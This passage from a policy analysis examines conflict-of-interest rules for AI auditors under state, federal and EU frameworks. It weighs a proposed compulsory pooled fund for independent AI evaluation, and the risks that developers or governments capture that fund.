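- An auditor can't audit a company if a financial, business or other relationship with it could reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence. A reasonable audit fee does not count as such a relationship by itself.
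- It can't audit a system or process that it helped to design or run.
- Nobody working on the audit may seek or discuss a job with the company.
- Nobody may audit work for which they had significant responsibility at the company in the previous 12 months.

These rules would have stopped the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic from working on a covered audit of the company. Accenture would have to explain why its joint business with Anthropic did not impair its independence. An earlier draft also barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the final act does not. An auditor can start discussing a job with the company the day after she finishes the audit, which may give her a reason to be lenient in its last week.

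The auditor owes its report to the company, not the public. The report must at least describe any gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received. The act also protects the auditor's employees if they report their own firm's violations to the state, which could help expose a manager who softened a finding. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead of the act's.

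California has mostly set up a system for audits that it does not yet require. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the laws were a first step and that she expected 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

### A duty to be audited in Illinois

Of the three states with major frontier AI laws, California, New York and Illinois, only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. The law also includes checks for conflicts of interest and rules on publishing the audit report.

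McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, says the auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other apart from the fee. The fee can't depend on the result. If a joint business counts as a financial interest, the rule would probably prevent Accenture from auditing Anthropic. It might also be a problem for a nonprofit that refuses fees but uses a developer's free credits. The bill gives the auditor a right to the access it reasonably needs. Without such a law, an evaluator can only ask for that right in a voluntary contract.

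The developer still decides whom to hire, and can hire someone else the next year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must have technical expertise and follow generally accepted auditing standards. These requirements should exclude firms that would approve any developer regardless of what they found. But if four firms qualify, each knows that the developer can still choose the most lenient.

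The audit is also narrow in scope. The auditor assesses whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. A developer's duties include publishing a safety framework that covers, among other things, its use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A developer could faithfully follow a weak framework, pass its audit and release a dangerous model. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between releases at the leading developers, so about six models could appear between yearly audits.

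A law cannot make auditors use methods that do not yet exist. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for AI audits. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company tells it. At the highest, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. They think that the second-lowest level is a realistic near-term goal for the most advanced developers, but that the top two are not yet feasible.

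### Connecticut, Congress and the White House

Connecticut has a voluntary pilot in which its Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five organisations to assess AI systems against risk standards set by the state. A policy institute must then evaluate the pilot and make recommendations, according to a bill analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). A company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case. The required evaluation is useful because it could compare how often each organisation passes a system, and any that passed almost everything would deserve a closer look.

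The FRONTIER AI Act would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by an organisation licensed through the Department of Commerce, to verify that they are reducing catastrophic risks. In October 2026, Kalkar and colleagues still listed the bill as only introduced. If Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

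A separate discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. That could matter more to a small evaluator than any rule on fees, because the cost of defending one lawsuit could put it out of business. But the draft would also override some state laws on AI, and states have so far done more than Congress to regulate evaluators.

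The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no legal force. Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord may lead some companies to hire auditors sooner than a law would, but nobody can sue a signatory for hiring a friendly auditor. Kalkar and colleagues regard it as an endorsement of self-regulation that risks devaluing independent verification.

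### What the EU code asks for

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is also voluntary. But the EU's AI Act places binding duties on developers of the most capable models, and following the code is one way to show that they meet them.

A developer that signs the code must normally have qualified independent outsiders, as well as its own staff, evaluate the model for each serious risk. It must give them adequate access, information, time and resources. The code defines independence as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and being free of its control when reaching conclusions. SB 813 uses similar wording but leaves out financial dependence. Instead, it has a weaker rule that financial relationships must not affect an IVO's judgement.

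The code exempts a developer from outside evaluation in two main cases. The first is when its model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough. The second is when the developer looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A developer that wanted no evaluator could offer terms nobody would accept, although a public call would make this easier to notice. The code leaves both the choice of evaluator and the payment to the developer.

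### How a pooled fund would work

Kalkar and colleagues proposed in November 2026 to take both away from the developer through a compulsory fund. They have a stake in the idea because their employers include Humane Intelligence, the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation and Civitaas Insights, and evaluators like these could receive money from the fund. It would also pay for evaluations of AI in ordinary uses such as schools and hiring, a subject several of them work on.

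The fund would operate in six steps:

1. Legislators require companies to pay an evaluation fee in advance. The fee rises with the expected work, such as the number of model families and the complexity of the tests, and smaller companies pay less.
2. A designation body decides which evaluators qualify, and for which kinds of work. A fund administrator inside that body, with its own separate governance, collects the fees. Developers and evaluators have no part in governing it.
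3. A public authority approves the fund's budget and fees, and an outside auditor checks its accounts every year.
4. Evaluators bid for an assessment by submitting a plan. A committee whose members serve fixed terms compares the plans on quality first and on price only among those that are good enough. A developer can object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or lack of skill, but it can't choose another.
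5. The administrator pays at agreed stages, such as the end of data collection. Nobody earns more for a favourable result or for finding more faults.
6. A protected reserve pays for repeat tests and for investigations after incidents. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator can block this work.

The reserve is particularly useful because it pays for repeat tests, which can catch a lenient evaluator even if the administrator chose her honestly. Suppose a fund pays for 40 assessments a year at $1.5 million each, or $60 million in total. Repeating one in five at the same price would cost another $12 million. The fund would make most of the same changes as the Gujarat pollution trial, but it would choose evaluators by competitive bidding or rotation instead of by lottery.

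Three other accounts would pay for shared methods and new evaluators, public reporting, and administration. Under the proposal, the administrator would not see the findings, since it only needs to know that an evaluator did its planned work. This would make it hard for the administrator to punish an evaluator for a particular conclusion. But the administrator would choose the panel that reviews a disputed finding, and it might struggle to find the right experts without learning what the dispute was about.

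Money would not give evaluators access to developers' information, so the proposal adds a neutral arbitrator with the power to order a developer to hand it over. An evaluator could also state publicly that it had received too little evidence to reach a judgement. At present, a developer that withholds records may get a vague report that reads like a pass.

### Who still depends on whom

Kalkar and colleagues model their compulsory fee on the one that funds the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of American public companies. Public companies and stockbrokers must pay the PCAOB's fee, and any that refuse face legal action. This protects the PCAOB's funding from companies that dislike its work.

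However, the fee pays only for the inspectors. Each company still chooses and pays the firm that audits its accounts, so the firm has a reason to please its client. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to withdraw an evaluator's accreditation. It would be much easier to create than a full pool, because evaluators and developers could keep their contracts. But developers would still control evaluators' income, and inspectors would have to notice how that income affects the findings.

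The trust behind Meta's Oversight Board protects the people who make the judgements. Meta has added money to it from time to time, but no law requires Meta to keep funding it. AI developers could jointly set up a similar trust without waiting for legislators. If five developers each promised a fifth of the money and one withdrew, evaluators would lose 20% of their funding instead of all of it. All five might still withdraw together if they came to dislike the results.

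Britain's financial regulator can order a bank to undergo an independent review at the bank's expense, and it can appoint the reviewer itself. This is simpler than a funding pool and still prevents the bank from choosing the reviewer it pays, but the regulator sometimes lets the bank make the appointment.

Payers keep some influence even when fees are compulsory. Drug companies have paid fees towards the American government's review of new medicines since 1992. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the drug regulator negotiates its performance targets with the industry. Companies can use these negotiations to push together for faster decisions, though none can buy a favourable one. An AI law that set fees permanently would give developers fewer chances to bargain, but fees set too low would be harder to correct.

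### Could someone capture the fund?

A pool replaces an evaluator's many possible clients with one administrator. In the earlier example, an evaluator with a $2 million budget had an expected loss of $400,000 because its main client might leave after a harsh report. If a pool paid its whole budget, and a harsh report created a 5% chance that it would get no assignments for two years, the expected loss would be:

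$2 million × 100% × 5% × 2 = $200,000

The pool halves the loss in this case, but at a 10% chance it would make no difference. For the pool to help, its administrator therefore has to be much less vindictive than a developer, because an evaluator that displeases the administrator has no other funder.

Developers could influence the administrator without a seat on its board. They have far more staff to spend on lobbying than evaluators do, and they can offer its employees better-paid jobs. The PCAOB has had similar trouble with KPMG, one of the firms it inspects. KPMG hired people from the PCAOB and obtained secret lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. In 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty for that and for cheating on training exams. A cooling-off period of a year or two for people moving between the administrator and the industry would help, as would publishing every assignment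 with the reasons for it.

Companies can also influence which findings matter by helping to write the law. Kalkar and colleagues describe a bill that Anthropic proposed to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an attack that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. A report of a smaller danger would not lead the government to act, whoever paid for the evaluation, though there is a reasonable argument for starting with the worst risks.

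Political pressure may be harder to resist than pressure from companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, removed the board's chair in 2021, and another chair resigned at the commission's request in 2025. That year, the House of Representatives also passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, although the provision did not become law. The board is funded by fees that the law makes compulsory, but these could not protect it from the government. Under the FRONTIER AI Act, a department led by a member of the president's cabinet would license evaluators, and a government that wanted to help its AI industry could license the more lenient ones.

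Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the designation body might be better outside government, partly for this reason. The nonprofit ABET, for example, accredits engineering degrees in the United States using published criteria, expert review and formal appeals. Fixed terms and a right of appeal for evaluators that lose their designation would make political dismissals slower and more visible, but they would not stop a determined legislature from closing the fund.

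### Are there enough evaluators?

Suppose five developers each release a model every two months, and an evaluator spends the 20 business days that AEF-1 recommends for many assessments on each type of risk in each model. The 30 releases a year would take 600 working days for each type of risk. A team has about 220 working days a year, so the evaluator would need about three teams for one type of risk and about 11 for four.

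A field with a few dozen organisations could probably manage this if their skills were evenly spread, but they are not. If only two teams can competently assess biological risks and one has a conflict of interest, the administrator has only one team to choose from, and a lottery offers no protection. To deal with the shortage, Kalkar and colleagues would introduce requirements gradually, test evaluators' skills, and use some of the fund to train new evaluators.

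Assignment could also separate a developer from the evaluator that knows its systems best. METR's team at Anthropic has spent months learning the company's tools, and a replacement might spend most of its 20 days finding the right records. Developers may also share less with an evaluator they did not choose. The proposal reduces this problem by having evaluators qualify for particular kinds of work and compete on detailed plans, so the committee would not assign a language specialist to test a model's knowledge of viruses. It also lets several evaluators work together, with one responsible for the result.

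A sensible compromise would let an evaluator stay with one developer for perhaps three years, while the fund paid a second team to repeat part of the evaluator's work. The evaluator would keep its knowledge of the developer, and the second team would have no relationship with the developer to protect.

### Room for one-person projects

Licensing can easily favour large firms. A consulting company can hire a lawyer to fill in the forms, but an evaluator working alone who spends six weeks on an application does no testing in that time.

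Both California laws allow an individual to qualify as an AI auditor, and AB 1405 limits the registration fee to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. The other duties could burden an individual more than the fee. An auditor must keep its evidence for 10 years, and the people on an audit must together have all the skills it requires, which one person may not have if the model is complex.

Kalkar and colleagues propose giving small evaluators lighter duties and approving each evaluator only for its own speciality, and both measures would help. Someone who tests how robots respond to malicious instructions could qualify for that alone, or work as a subcontractor on a larger assessment. Small evaluators should have less paperwork but meet the same independence rules, since a reader has as much reason to worry about a small evaluator's shares in a developer as about a large one's.

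A law should also leave people free to publish criticism without a licence. AB 1405 bans anyone from conducting a covered audit unless they register. Read literally, the ban might cover an unpaid blogger who examines whether a developer's safety controls comply with California law. Legislators probably did not intend this, because the act defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party. The state agency can adopt regulations clarifying that unpaid public research is exempt.

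### The case for public money

Kalkar and colleagues want developers, rather than taxpayers, to pay for evaluation because their models create the risks. But some useful evaluations would be hard to fund this way. An American fund would struggle to collect fees from a foreign company whose model anyone can download, and nobody would pay much to learn how well a commercial model works in a language with few wealthy users.

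Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, give a more general reason for public support. Benchmarks lose their value as models learn to solve the easier questions or see the answers in training, so someone has to keep replacing them. The new questions have to be harder, and few experts can write them. A private producer pays the full cost of this work but receives only part of the benefit. In the paper's model, society would choose the investment *I* that maximises

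V(B) − C(I)

where B is the validity of the benchmark, V is its value to everyone and C is the cost. A private producer instead maximises

αV(B) − C(I), with α between 0 and 1

because it captures only a share α of the value. Suppose that for $1 million an evaluator could replace its outdated questions, and that the better test would be worth $4 million to insurers, government agencies and users. If the evaluator could recover only 20% of that value, it would earn $800,000 and lose money, so it would keep the old questions. Everyone together would miss a net gain of $3 million.

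The result follows from the assumption that α is below 1, so the model does not show how large the shortfall is. The assumption is plausible, since people who read a published score usually pay nothing for it. Esposito and Zhang recommend public or "quasi-public" investment, and a compulsory fee on developers could count as quasi-public. Their argument therefore supports collective funding more strongly than it supports taxes in particular.

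Taxes may be best spent on what a pool of developers' fees is likely to miss. A government could pay for tests of foreign open models, tests in neglected languages and small evaluators' first projects, while developers paid for assessments of their own systems. It could also require independent evaluation of any model it buys, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. This would need no new duty on the whole industry, and if the government chose and paid the evaluator itself, it could start before a pooled fund existed.
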